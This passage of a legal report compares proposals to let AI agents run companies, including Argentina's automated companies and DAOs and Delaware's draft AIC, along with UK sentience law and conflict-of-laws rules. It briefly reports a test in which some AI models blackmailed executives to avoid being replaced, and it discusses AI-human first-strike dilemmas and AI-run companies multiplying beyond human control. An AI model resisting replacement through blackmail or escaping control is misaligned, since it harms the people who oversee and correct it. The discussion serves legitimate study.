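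Scherer did accept that an AI system could control an LLC so fully that it had the practical equivalent of legal personhood. An owner can get nearly the same result without Bayern's method by signing the agreement and then never interfering, though the owner can still change their mind. The software is then in the position of a Roman slave with a *peculium*, a fund the slave could trade with but the master could take back at any time.

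Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, thought that companies without human controllers would do best in crime because the police would have nobody to arrest.

### Wyoming and the Marshall Islands

The legislators who first gave software a formal place in company law were mostly thinking about cryptocurrency. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group whose members usually vote with digital tokens. Its rules run as smart contracts, programs that carry out transactions automatically on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger). If a DAO doesn't register as some kind of company, a court may treat it as an ordinary partnership, and each member may be liable for all its debts.

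Wyoming offered DAOs the protection of an LLC in 2021. The founders could declare the company "algorithmically managed" if its smart contracts could be updated. A DAO that did nothing for a year would dissolve. In 2022 the legislature narrowed the management option slightly by giving control to the members, either alone or together with the smart contracts. The Marshall Islands, which already earned fees from registering foreign ships, passed its own DAO law the same year.

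These laws let software share in running a company, but the company still had members. The laws were also written for simpler software. A typical smart contract pays out money after the members vote for it, whereas an AI agent could decide whom to pay and why. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) makes a similar distinction between the blockchain laws and Delaware's proposal, which would let an AI agent be the company's manager.

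### Argentina's automated companies

The Argentine government submitted its bill to Congress on 29 May 2026, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval. The bill would replace the country's entire 1972 companies law. Only one of the bill's 277 articles defines the automated company.

Article 14 of Argentina's bill, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), covers companies of any type that do business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and need no employees or other human staff for their ordinary operation. The founders must declare this in the bylaws and include the word "Automatizada" in the company's name. The company is liable with its own assets for any damage its systems cause.

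The definition depends on whether the company needs workers, not on whether a human is in charge. Quinn describes Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna sets the prices, manages the stock and hires employees. Under Article 14, the shop would not count as automated because it has employees. A website that sells computer-generated horoscopes might count, even if a human director made every important decision.

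Article 3 makes every company a legal person, so an automated company could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued like any other Argentine company. The AI system running it would not gain these capacities.

The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) describes human shareholders as optional, which is true only in that a shareholder can be another company. Article 1 requires one or more persons who commit themselves to contribute, and an AI system is not a person in Argentine law. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* similarly described the existing law as having no concept of a company without persons. Article 24 would let a single-member company be the only member of another, so the nearest human owner could be several companies away.

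Much of the talk about companies without humans better fits Articles 258 to 265 of the bill, which create the DAO, a new type of company whose technical protocol can govern it wholly or partly autonomously. A DAO needs at least one human legal representative to act for it whenever the law requires a human. Representatives are liable only if they cause harm on purpose, abuse their powers, or break the law, the bylaws or their instructions. Fossaceca, in *Algocracia y DAO*, recommends compliance measures to help them avoid liability. If anti-money-laundering rules require the DAO to register with the authorities, one representative must also be its compliance officer.

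A DAO also needs a promoter, the person who signs the founding document and sets the company up. The promoter has unlimited liability only for the obligations involved in forming and registering the company, a limit that is easy to miss in reports emphasizing the unlimited liability. Once the DAO is registered, it takes over those obligations, releasing the promoter. If the DAO caused its customers heavy losses a year later, they would have no claim against the promoter under this rule. The bill uses "person" for the promoter but "human person" for the representative, so a company could probably be the promoter.

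The bill has made slow progress. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister who designed it, defended it before a Senate committee in June. Muñoz's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (2026) reports objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The committee resumed debate on the bill in August and heard specialists who disagreed about it, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026). That month the government decided to amend the bill, and El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the main change would concern automated companies. Article 14 may therefore not pass in its original form.

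There is no sign that either chamber had passed the bill by early December 2026. If Congress passes it, it will take effect 180 days after publication. The lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, has a separate company law bill that also covers automated companies, but its title, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, includes the words "human responsibility".

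### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. In July 2025 its governor signed the Delaware General Assembly's *HJR 7* (2025), a resolution that requires the state's AI commission to work with the Secretary of State on a regulatory sandbox for AI agents, a supervised trial in which companies may be exempt from some rules.

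The Delaware General Assembly's 36-page draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), followed in June 2026. It would create a legal entity called the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, presented the plan in July with John Nay, the chief executive of Norm Ai. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that software already does business on its own and that a legal identity would make its conduct traceable.

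An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. It could sue and be sued in its own name and do whatever was necessary or convenient for its stated purpose, including owning property and making contracts. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that "Anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company". When asked whether that included running a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough", but didn't think a company would do it.

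The manager of an AIC must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that decides and acts on predetermined goals without routine human supervision. The agent must keep a signed record of every action it takes. If the company loses its manager, the owner must appoint another AI agent within 30 days and run the business in the meantime.

An AIC can have only one member. The general rule allows that member to be a human or a Delaware business, but sandbox applicants must be Delaware entities, and the draft's definition of "entity" excludes individuals. The only human an AIC needs is therefore the member's representative, whose contact details the company must give to its registered agent (the local office that receives legal papers for it). The representative acts for the member and doesn't have to approve what the AI manager does.

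A fraud claim normally requires proof that someone knew a statement was false, which is difficult if no human made it. The draft's unusual solution is to presume that an AI agent and its company know any fact the agent possesses or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". For a model trained on much of the internet, this could be an enormous number of facts. The draft also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences a prudent person could have foreseen.

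The draft also comes closer to treating the software as a person than Argentina's bill does. Its definition of "person" includes an AI agent when the word refers to the manager, and it makes the operating agreement binding on the agent as well as on the company and the member. On the broad version of the Orthodox View, anything with even one legal duty is a person. Kurki's bundle theory gives a more sensible result. The agent has a role in company law, but it can't own anything, has no protection from deletion, and has no money to pay for a breach.

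### Who pays when an AIC can't

The member's main benefit is a liability shield. The AIC alone owes its debts, and the member isn't responsible for the AI's actions merely for owning the company. The member loses this protection by using the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or by letting it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. Protection against agency-law claims also requires the AIC to have had adequate capital at the time.

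To meet that test, an AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum set by the Secretary of State, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash. The member must put in more money whenever the company needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and a creditor can enforce this obligation.

The top-up duty may undermine the shield. Suppose the minimum is $100,000 and an AIC has $300,000 in cash and no debts. Its software directs a lorry into a cyclist, who wins $2 million in damages. An ordinary LLC would pay what it had and its owner would lose the business. On a literal reading, the AIC's member would have to add more than $1.8 million, because the company's assets must exceed its liabilities by over $100,000. The member would then be covering almost all of a judgment that the shield is meant to protect them from.

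A court might reconcile the two rules by limiting the duty to ordinary business needs. If it didn't, the cyclist would be well protected, but few owners would want an AIC. Corporate lawyers have also raised other concerns about the plan. Jenkins (2026) reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether the entity would provide the intended protection. Jenkins's own objection is that nobody should want to "protect the owners of Skynet from liability", a reference to the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

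### The sandbox and its gatekeepers

A company that wanted to run an AIC would have to apply to a committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, or people they designate. The applicant would have to prove that it has enough capital and swear that it can shut down the AI agent. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the programme would end after 30 months.

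Before dealing with anyone, an AIC must disclose that it is part of a temporary test, that Delaware doesn't endorse it, and where to complain. It may test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, so individual consumers seem to be excluded. That would limit the harm a bad AIC could do through its contracts, but it wouldn't protect the cyclist.

The Secretary of State could suspend an AIC immediately and order its dissolution. The company could appeal to the committee but not beyond it. The public could do little to check the regulators' work, because most records companies submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The committee would have to publish a final report, but only after the tests ended.

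The people promoting the plan also have an interest in it. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) points out that one author of the July proposal would run the programme and the other founded the firm building it. Delaware earns more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, from the companies registered there. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI commission that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". These interests are a good reason to want the sandbox's records open, though not a reason to reject it.

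The draft needs the votes of three-fifths of all members in each house (25 of 41 representatives and 13 of 21 senators) and then the governor's signature. Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that nobody had introduced it, and legislators expect to consider it in 2027. Governor Matt Meyer seems keen. He replied "On it!" in April when the investor Mark Cuban suggested that a state should let people form companies with an AI agent.

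Congress has no vote on the plan, but according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Meyer on 26 October for documents.

The Argentine and Delaware proposals compare as follows:

| | Argentina: automated company | Argentina: DAO | Delaware: AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining feature | Needs no human staff | A technical protocol governs it | An AI agent manages it |
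| Can own, contract and sue | Yes | Yes | Yes, within its stated purpose |
| Owners | One or more people or companies | Members whose identity the system records | One Delaware entity, during the trial |
| Human role | Depends on the type of company | Legal representative | Member's representative |
| Capital | No special minimum | No special minimum | State sets a minimum, and the owner must top it up |
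| Entry | Registration | Registration | Committee approval, then registration |
| Position in December 2026 | Before the Senate, with changes promised | Before the Senate | Draft not yet introduced |

Whether other jurisdictions would have to accept any of these companies is a separate question, but their customers and victims could easily live elsewhere.

### Harari against Milei

President Javier Milei's main argument is that people harmed by an AI system need someone with money to claim against. He made it in the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), a signed statement published on 18 June in reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had attacked the Argentine plan. Milei wrote that he would rather have "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than no protection at all. If AI-run companies are riskier than human-run ones, he argued, it is even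 more important to know which assets back them.

Without a separate company, the victim can usually seek payment from the human or company that deployed the AI. A separate company may leave the victim worse off, because its owner can put a small sum into it and keep the rest out of reach. Milei's argument would be strong if the software otherwise had no owner and no assets. Article 14 requires no minimum capital or insurance, and Article 2 forbids public registries to restrict or add conditions to what the law allows. His argument therefore fits Delaware's draft, which has capital rules, better than it fits his own bill.

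The Argentine bill does have one useful protection for victims. Under Article 3, a court can disregard the company and hold its owners or controllers liable if they used it to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, and the victim needn't prove intent. Courts must apply this rule narrowly, though, and the victim would still need the time and money for a lawsuit.

Harari objected that an AI system can't go to prison, so it may behave recklessly. He also argued that an AI would do everything it could to avoid bankruptcy, its equivalent of death. Milei thought these claims contradicted each other, because an AI that fears bankruptcy that much has more to lose than a human executive and should be more careful to stay within the law.

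The contradiction is less clear than Milei thinks. The threat of bankruptcy can make a failing company reckless, even though it makes a healthy one cautious. Take a company with $10,000 left and a $50,000 debt due next month. It will fail if it does nothing, so a fraud with a one in ten chance of raising the money looks worth trying, especially as the victims will bear most of the loss. Human managers face the same temptation, but they can go to prison even if their company goes bankrupt. Kurki's argument about deterring AI systems with fines also works only while there are assets left to take.

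Milei is right that human executives cheat too, and he cites Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. He says automated companies would face the same penalties as others. But several of Enron's executives went to prison, and prison has no obvious equivalent for an AI manager. According to legal commentary on the bill reported by The Next Web, directors would still have to answer for the conduct of an AI system they had set up or were overseeing. This protects people only if the company has such a director and a court can connect the director to the harm.

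Harari's larger fear is that legal personhood would give AI systems access to finance and politics. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company. Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", after the colonial city the Dutch built where Jayakarta had stood.

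Milei answered that the Dutch state had given the company military powers and the right to make treaties, and that no automated company would have either. That is a fair reply to the analogy, but it doesn't address the influence companies gain by ordinary means, such as lobbying and donations. In the United States, an AIC could claim the protection for political spending that *Citizens United* gave to corporations, and its AI manager could decide where the money went.

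Milei also expects AI to make companies smaller and more numerous, because it lowers the cost of starting one, and he regards this as a safeguard against concentrated power. Even if he is right about the number of companies, thousands of them running on one developer's model could all make the same mistake at once, and the developer would have influence over all of them. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, sided with Harari for a different reason. He thinks AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

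### Giving AI something to lose

In a 2024 paper, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein considered a more alarming problem than unpaid damages, which is that humans and advanced AI systems with conflicting goals could attack each other. If humans can switch the systems off or take whatever they have, both sides have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein analysed this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace.

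As an invented example, suppose each side gets 3 points if both keep the peace, 5 if it disables the other without a fight, 0 if the other disables it, and 1 if both attack. Humans score higher by attacking, whether the AI keeps the peace (5 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0). The same is true for the AI, so both attack and get 1 point each.

Now suppose they can also trade, and each gains 1 point for every year of peaceful business. An attack still brings 5 points at most, but peace is worth 6 after three years and more after that. If both sides expect the trade to continue, neither has a good reason to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want advanced AI systems to be able to own property, make contracts and sue those who wrong them. A ban on cruelty to AI systems wouldn't have the same effect, because it would give them nothing to trade.

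The argument works only if AI systems keep needing something from humans. An AI that could run its own power stations and factories might gain little from trade, and one that could win easily might not wait three years. The proposal is also hard to test in advance because the systems it is meant to restrain don't yet have the independence it would give them.

Neither Argentina nor Delaware proposes letting an AI own property, as Salib and Goldstein do. An AIC's profits belong to its member, who can change the agent's structure and training. If the company lost a lawsuit, the AI would lose nothing of its own. The AI's developer could train it to care about the company's balance sheet, but the same is true of any software that manages money today. A legislature would have to let the AI keep some of what it earned to give it a stake of its own, and that would also make the AI harder to control.

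Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre put that danger first in "The Rights Monster", a November 2026 essay. They warn that giving AI rights could lead humans to lose control of it, and that AI-run companies could copy themselves. Human founders need time to hire managers for each new company, but an AI manager could run a thousand companies as soon as it had enough computing power. Each company could have its own assets and limited liability, so a victim who won a case against one would have no automatic claim on the others' assets.

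Argentina's bill would make such copying fairly easy. Public registries would have to register a simplified share company within 24 hours if its papers met the formal requirements, and one single-member company could own another, forming a chain. Article 3 would let courts reach whoever controlled the chain, but only case by case.

Delaware's draft is stricter. It forbids an AIC from being the member of another AIC, which blocks the simplest form of Bayern's circular ownership. It also requires a separate application for each new business idea. An AIC could perhaps still own an ordinary LLC that applied to run a second AIC, but the committee could refuse the application. If the tests go well, Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move AICs from the sandbox into permanent law. Legislators would then have to decide who, if anyone, should do the committee's job.

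## Moral status in law: Britain's sentience committee and its open question on AI

Argentina and Delaware are considering legal forms that would make AI systems more useful in business. A legislature that thought an AI system might suffer would more likely start from animal law, which protects animals for their own sake by giving people duties, without making the animals legal persons. In England and Wales, the Animal Welfare Act 2006 requires anyone who keeps a dog to feed it properly and protect it from pain, and makes it a crime to cause it unnecessary suffering. A prosecutor can take the owner to court, so the dog doesn't need to be able to sue.

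Defra's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) reproduce Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which also places a duty on governments. It requires the EU and its member states to pay "full regard" to animal welfare in areas such as farming, fisheries, transport and research, "since animals are sentient beings". The same article requires them to respect national customs on religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage, which leaves plenty of room for exceptions.

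When Britain was preparing to leave the EU, some members of Parliament tried to copy Article 13 into British law. The government refused but promised to consider legislation of its own. This eventually led to the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*.

### How crabs came under the Act

The bill that the government introduced in May 2021 covered only vertebrates. The environment ministry, Defra, had already commissioned a review of the evidence on two groups of invertebrates: cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and decapods, such as crabs and prawns. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 studies. Nobody can observe an animal's feelings directly, so they used eight criteria:

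1. The animal has nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to damage.
2. It has brain regions that integrate information from different sources.
3. Its nociceptors are connected to those regions.
4. Painkillers or local anaesthetics change its responses.
5. It balances a threat against a possible reward.
6. It protects itself in flexible ways when injured or threatened.
7. It learns by association, which is more than getting used to something or becoming more sensitive to it.
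8. When injured, it behaves as if it values painkillers or anaesthetics.

An experiment by the biologist Robyn Crook illustrates the last criterion. Octopuses she had injected with acid came to prefer the chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic, while uninjured octopuses did not.

Birch and colleagues rated how confident they were that each group of animals met each criterion, then counted the ratings of "high" or "very high". Three such ratings counted as substantial evidence of sentience, five as strong and seven as very strong. Octopuses received seven and true crabs five.

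Some of their relatives scored much lower, mainly because few scientists had studied them. Nautiluses and penaeid shrimps, a family that includes many farmed prawns, scored only one. Birch and colleagues still recommended protecting all cephalopods and decapods, pointing out that the law already protects every vertebrate based on research on a few species, such as laboratory rats. That is a fair point about consistency, but it means the law covers some animals because of their relatives' scores.

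The review came out on 19 November 2021, and the House of Lords added both groups to the bill less than three weeks later.

### What the committee can make a minister do

The Act requires the government to maintain an Animal Sentience Committee, with members appointed by a minister. The committee can examine any UK government policy, except on matters devolved to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. It reports on whether ministers have had "all due regard" to how the policy might harm animals' welfare. A minister must then reply to Parliament within three months, not counting Parliament's longer breaks. The minister doesn't have to change the policy, and Defra says animal welfare need not take precedence over other considerations.

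The Animal Sentience Committee has reported on subjects including rental law and online safety. In a March 2026 report, it welcomed new restrictions on lead ammunition but warned that non-lead ammunition could kill less reliably if hunters didn't adapt how they shoot. It also doubted that three years was long enough to replace the lead bullets used to put down livestock. In the UK government's *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report* (2026), published on 31 July, ministers replied that regulators had already extended the period from 18 months, and that hunters who followed best practice could avoid the reliability problem. They promised to monitor the guidance for hunters but announced no change to the rules.

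This is a weak duty, though it does make ministers give their reasons in public. It also doesn't guarantee the animals protection from cruelty. Meredith and Hawkins (2026), two members of the committee, point out that the Animal Welfare Act 2006 still covers only vertebrates. A lobster therefore counts as sentient when ministers make policy, but the Act's ban on unnecessary suffering doesn't apply to it. The law on animal experiments protects octopuses but not crabs.

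### Trying the criteria on a language model

The Act that created Britain's sentience committee lists the animals that qualify, and the committee says defining sentience is outside its work. Ministers can add only other invertebrates to the list, with Parliament's approval. The Act defines invertebrates as animals, so including AI would take a new Act. Tony Rost, who based his proposed review of American bans on the committee, wrongly writes in The Regulatory Review that Britain created it "rather than legislating which species qualify".

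Parts of the British procedure could still work for AI. A government could commission a scientific review, grade the evidence without waiting for certainty, and make ministers answer to a committee. None of this would require making an AI system a legal person, so it wouldn't give developers a new way to avoid liability.

The criteria would not work for language models. The first three require nerves or a brain, and the fourth and eighth depend on drugs that act on a nervous system. A language model therefore fails five of the eight, but unless feelings require a nervous system, which is disputed, those failures are very weak evidence about whether it has feelings.

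The other three criteria are too easy for a language model to meet. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) describes a test in which a developer gave 16 AI models access to email at a fictional company. Some blackmailed the company's executives when they learned that it planned to replace them or that its aims conflicted with theirs. This looks like flexible self-protection. In 2024 Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues, including Birch, had language models play a game in which the highest-scoring choice came with a stated level of pain. Several models gave up points once the stated pain was severe enough, which looks like balancing a threat against a reward. Language models also learn from feedback during training. Someone who took this evidence at face value could credit a model with all three criteria, which is enough for "substantial" evidence of sentience.

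Unlike an octopus, a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including descriptions of what people do when they are hurt or afraid. It can therefore reproduce that behaviour whether or not it feels anything. Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem. It makes the behaviour poor evidence of sentience, but it doesn't show that the model has no feelings.

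One response is to look at how a system works inside. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues used scientific theories to compile a list of indicators of consciousness. One theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, and researchers can check whether an AI system does something similar. This method is only as reliable as the theory behind it, and it assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, also start from the architecture of AI systems and argue that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious.

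Even with a convincing test, lawmakers would still have to decide what to prohibit. Birch and colleagues were highly confident that removing a crab's claws makes it suffer, and they recommended bringing back a British ban on the practice. Nobody can yet list, with similar confidence, the practices that would make a language model suffer. Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as one individual, a question Brunell's case in Vermont had already raised.

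### What researchers and developers think

The best-known figures on AI researchers' opinions come from Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, along with 825 American adults. They asked how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by various dates. The median answers were:

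| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Already exists (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

Rost's figure of 25 to 30% for the researchers seems to combine the two groups. The researchers' own median for 2034 was 25%, and they disagreed widely.

The survey is better evidence that people who build AI take the possibility of AI suffering seriously than of how likely it is. Dreksler and colleagues defined subjective experience broadly enough to include a system that sees the world from its own point of view but never feels good or bad. AI researchers also aren't necessarily experts on consciousness, and they answered before the current generation of models existed.

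Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before giving it some moral consideration. The median answer among the researchers surveyed was 65%. Birch and others argue that a realistic possibility is enough to justify precautions. Two people could therefore agree that a system has a 25% chance of subjective experience and still disagree about whether to do anything.

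Both groups were more willing to give such systems duties than rights. Large majorities thought that an AI system with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions, while support was lowest for freedoms and civil rights such as voting. Both groups were divided on whether the law should protect such a system's welfare for its own sake. They were much less willing to protect AI systems than animals, and treated AI systems more like businesses.

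The developers disagree too. Anthropic describes the moral status of its model Claude as "deeply uncertain", according to The Regulatory Review. In 2025 it gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models have welfare. In April 2026 its researchers reported that emotion-like representations inside a model affect its behaviour, but cautioned that this doesn't show whether the model feels anything. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman has called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous".

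Both positions can suit a company. Rost mentions critics who think developers use uncertainty about consciousness to deflect oversight. But legal protection for models would be expensive for a company that sells access to them. This is a good reason not to leave the question to developers.

No legislature appears to have considered a law to protect AI systems from suffering. The closest text in this comparison is South Korea's 2007 draft robot charter, which included an instruction to users not to abuse robots but never became law. Several American bills would declare AI non-sentient. A country that passed an AI welfare law would have to consider that developers could run their systems elsewhere.

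### The Law Commission's question

In Britain, the Law Commission raised the possibility of AI personhood because of liability, not welfare. Its July 2025 discussion paper addresses the same responsibility gap as the European Parliament's 2017 resolution. For example, a doctor might reasonably follow the advice of a well-tested medical system and harm a patient because of an undetected bias in its training data.

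The Law Commission's main arguments for and against legal personality also appear in the debate over electronic persons. Personality could close gaps in liability, but developers could use AI systems as "liability shields", and the systems would need money to pay damages. Like Kurki, the Law Commission suggests that liability could give the systems a reason to behave safely. It adds that personality could encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, but this would also make the systems liability shields, and someone else would have to bear the cost.

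The paper doesn't propose a reform, and its discussion of personality is mostly about practical difficulties. Lawmakers would have to decide which systems qualify. A spam filter seems easy to exclude, but an AI agent that plans and books a holiday is harder to classify. Scholars have suggested autonomy, awareness and intentionality as tests. Only awareness comes close to the question of sentience, and the Law Commission doesn't explain how anyone would measure awareness.

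An AI with legal personality would also need some form of identification, as people have names and birth dates. If it had owners with limited liability, they would probably have to register it and disclose who controlled it, as companies do. Courts would have to decide how to punish it for crimes and how careful it must be. Judges normally compare a doctor with a reasonable doctor, but that comparison works badly for a system that is better than doctors at some tasks and worse at others. Courts already face a version of this problem when they judge people who use AI, and giving AI legal personality wouldn't remove it.

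Official work since then has gone in another direction. The Law Commission's *Fourteenth programme of law reform* (September 2025) has ten projects, none of them on AI personality. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding legal statement on harm caused by AI. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's conclusion that an AI system has no legal personality in English law and can't owe duties. An employer can be liable for an employee who uses AI negligently, but not for the AI system as if it were an employee.

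The taskforce thought existing law could deal with most cases, but it noted a limit in the rules on defective products, which make producers liable without fault. These rules generally cover AI only when it is part of a physical product, so they would apply to a robot but not to most chatbots. The Law Commission's proposals of 8 October 2026, described on its page *Product liability*, would treat AI systems as products even when a company supplies them online. If a victim had exceptional difficulty proving a defect, the court could presume one unless the defendant showed otherwise. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish final recommendations in late 2027.

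## When one jurisdiction recognises what another refuses: regulatory arbitrage

An English court can't treat an AI system as a person, but it may one day have to deal with a company that Delaware or Argentina allowed an AI system to run. Judges handle such cases with conflict-of-laws rules, which determine when they apply another jurisdiction's law instead of their own. Those rules also determine what anyone can gain from regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing where to register, file or operate to get the most convenient rule.

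Countries do not recognise every legal status granted elsewhere. Stephen Thaler's South African patent gave him no rights in Switzerland, because each country's patents are independent. Most countries do recognise one another's companies, usually without asking who or what makes a company's decisions. An AI system therefore has better prospects abroad acting through a company than as a legal person in its own right.

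### Which law a company belongs to

Britain, the Netherlands and the American states apply the incorporation rule, under which a company exists, wherever it does business, if its founders followed the law of the place where they registered it. A London judge dealing with a Delaware company uses Delaware law to decide whether the company exists, who may sign for it and whether its owners have to pay its debts.

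Germany and several other European countries traditionally used the real seat rule, which applies the law of the place where people actually run the company. Suppose the founders register a company in Delaware but manage it from Munich. Under the strict version of the rule, German law applies, and because the founders haven't followed German formation rules, they have no company. They can then be personally liable for what they thought were the company's debts. The rule is meant to stop founders from avoiding local protections for creditors and employees.

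A company's real seat is hard to locate when an AI manages it. German courts look for the place where management's basic decisions are put into day-to-day practice, but a model can run in data centres in three countries and be moved overnight. The best substitute is probably the location of the humans who can replace the AI, because relying on the server's location would let the owner choose the applicable law by choosing a server.

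American states also apply the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of a company's home state governs relations among its shareholders, directors and officers. LoPucki (2018) argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that this description is misleading because the home state's law also affects outsiders. It determines who may form a company, what they must disclose, how much human involvement the company needs and when creditors can pursue its owners. Other states mostly just require the company to register, pay a fee and name a local agent to receive legal papers, whether it comes from Delaware or Buenos Aires. A few places, including California and Japan, apply some of their own company law to foreign companies that are really local businesses.

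Under the public policy exception, courts can also refuse to apply foreign law, or to recognise a status it creates, if the result would offend basic local principles. In 1772 Lord Mansfield freed James Somerset, an enslaved man whose owner had brought him from America to England and wanted to ship him to Jamaica. Colonial law made Somerset property, but Mansfield found no English law that allowed his detention.

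A court could try to use the exception against a foreign company run by AI, but it would have to explain why it objected to that when companies at home already let software trade shares and set prices. Refusing to recognise the software itself as a person would be easier to justify, and Utah has already written that refusal into law.

### Centros and the free movement of algorithms

EU law overrides the real seat rule for companies from other member states. In 1992 a Danish couple, Marianne and Tony Bryde, acquired an English company called Centros, through which they planned to do business only in Denmark. English law required almost no capital, while Danish law would have required 200,000 kroner (about €27,000). The Brydes were using the English company to avoid the Danish minimum, and the Danish authorities refused to register a branch for that reason.

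The European Court of Justice ruled in 1999 that Denmark had to register the branch anyway. It held that choosing the member state with the least restrictive company law is not in itself an abuse. In 2002 the Court applied the same reasoning to Überseering, a Dutch company trying to sue a builder in Germany. German courts had refused to let the case proceed because the company had moved its real seat to Germany without forming a German company. The Court held that Germany had to accept that the company existed.

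Member states can still act against fraud. They can also restrict foreign companies for a pressing public reason, but only if the restriction does not discriminate, suits its purpose and goes no further than necessary.

Thomas Burri, a law professor at the University of St Gallen, applied these rulings to AI in *Free Movement of Algorithms* (2018). He considers companies built with Shawn Bayern's method, in which an operating agreement puts software in charge and the human founder withdraws. Burri argues that if one member state allows such a company, the others must recognise it, even if their own law would not permit it. One permissive country could therefore open the whole EU market to such companies.

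Burri allows one exception. If no human has any control over the company, a state might be unable to enforce its criminal law, and it may take measures to solve that problem, such as requiring the company to name a responsible human on its letterhead or in a register. It could not refuse to recognise the company, because that would go further than necessary and wouldn't help enforce the law.

The argument is strong where it relies on *Centros*, since an AI-run company is still a company, and the judges didn't ask how the Brydes made their decisions. But it depends on some member state allowing AI-run companies. Germany requires a human managing director for its most common type of company. Britain, where the Brydes registered their company, has left the EU, and its company law prohibits the circular ownership that Bayern's second version needs. LoPucki suggests instead forming a ring of companies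 from several countries, including some where governments don't record who owns a company.

Burri's exception could also bring a company run by software back under human control. If a state can require a human who answers for the company's crimes, the company has to find someone willing to accept that risk, and few people would accept it without the power to stop the software.

No court seems to have tested the argument, but a practical test may be coming. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) reports that a pilot using EU limited companies is under development. The European Commission's *Marco de legislación societaria del 28.º régimen* (2026) proposes an EU-wide company form, EU Inc., alongside the national ones. Even if the final law required an EU Inc. to have human directors, that alone would not stop a member state from allowing a national company without them.

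### A contract in Utah and an accident in Hamburg

Suppose Delaware enacts its draft law and someone forms an artificial intelligence company (AIC) that operates cranes by remote control. The AIC signs a contract in Salt Lake City with a Utah steel company to run the cranes at its depot in Hamburg. Its AI manager misjudges a load, and a steel beam falls on a lorry driver waiting to collect a delivery. He suffers €2 million in damage.

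The AIC might not have permission to operate outside Delaware. The Delaware General Assembly's draft describes the trial as limited access to the Delaware market. It lets the committee in charge make agreements with regulators in other states and countries so that AICs can operate there, and the example assumes the committee has made such an agreement.

Utah would probably recognise the AIC, because Delaware law created it and Utah generally accepts other states' companies. Some doubt remains because the AIC is a new type of company. After Wyoming created the first American form of limited liability company in 1977, lawyers were unsure for years whether other states would respect its liability shield.

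Utah's ban on AI personhood probably doesn't change this, because the Utah Code doesn't list companies among the things it bars from personhood, and the AIC is a separate entity from the software that manages it. A Utah judge who let the AIC sue the steel company for an unpaid bill would be recognising a company rather than the software.

Utah's ban applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so an opponent could argue that it covers the AIC because the AIC is just an AI system in a legal wrapper. This argument is too broad, because it would also threaten any Utah company that left its decisions to software. It would be stronger against one of Bayern's companies without members, which have no owner who could replace the AI.

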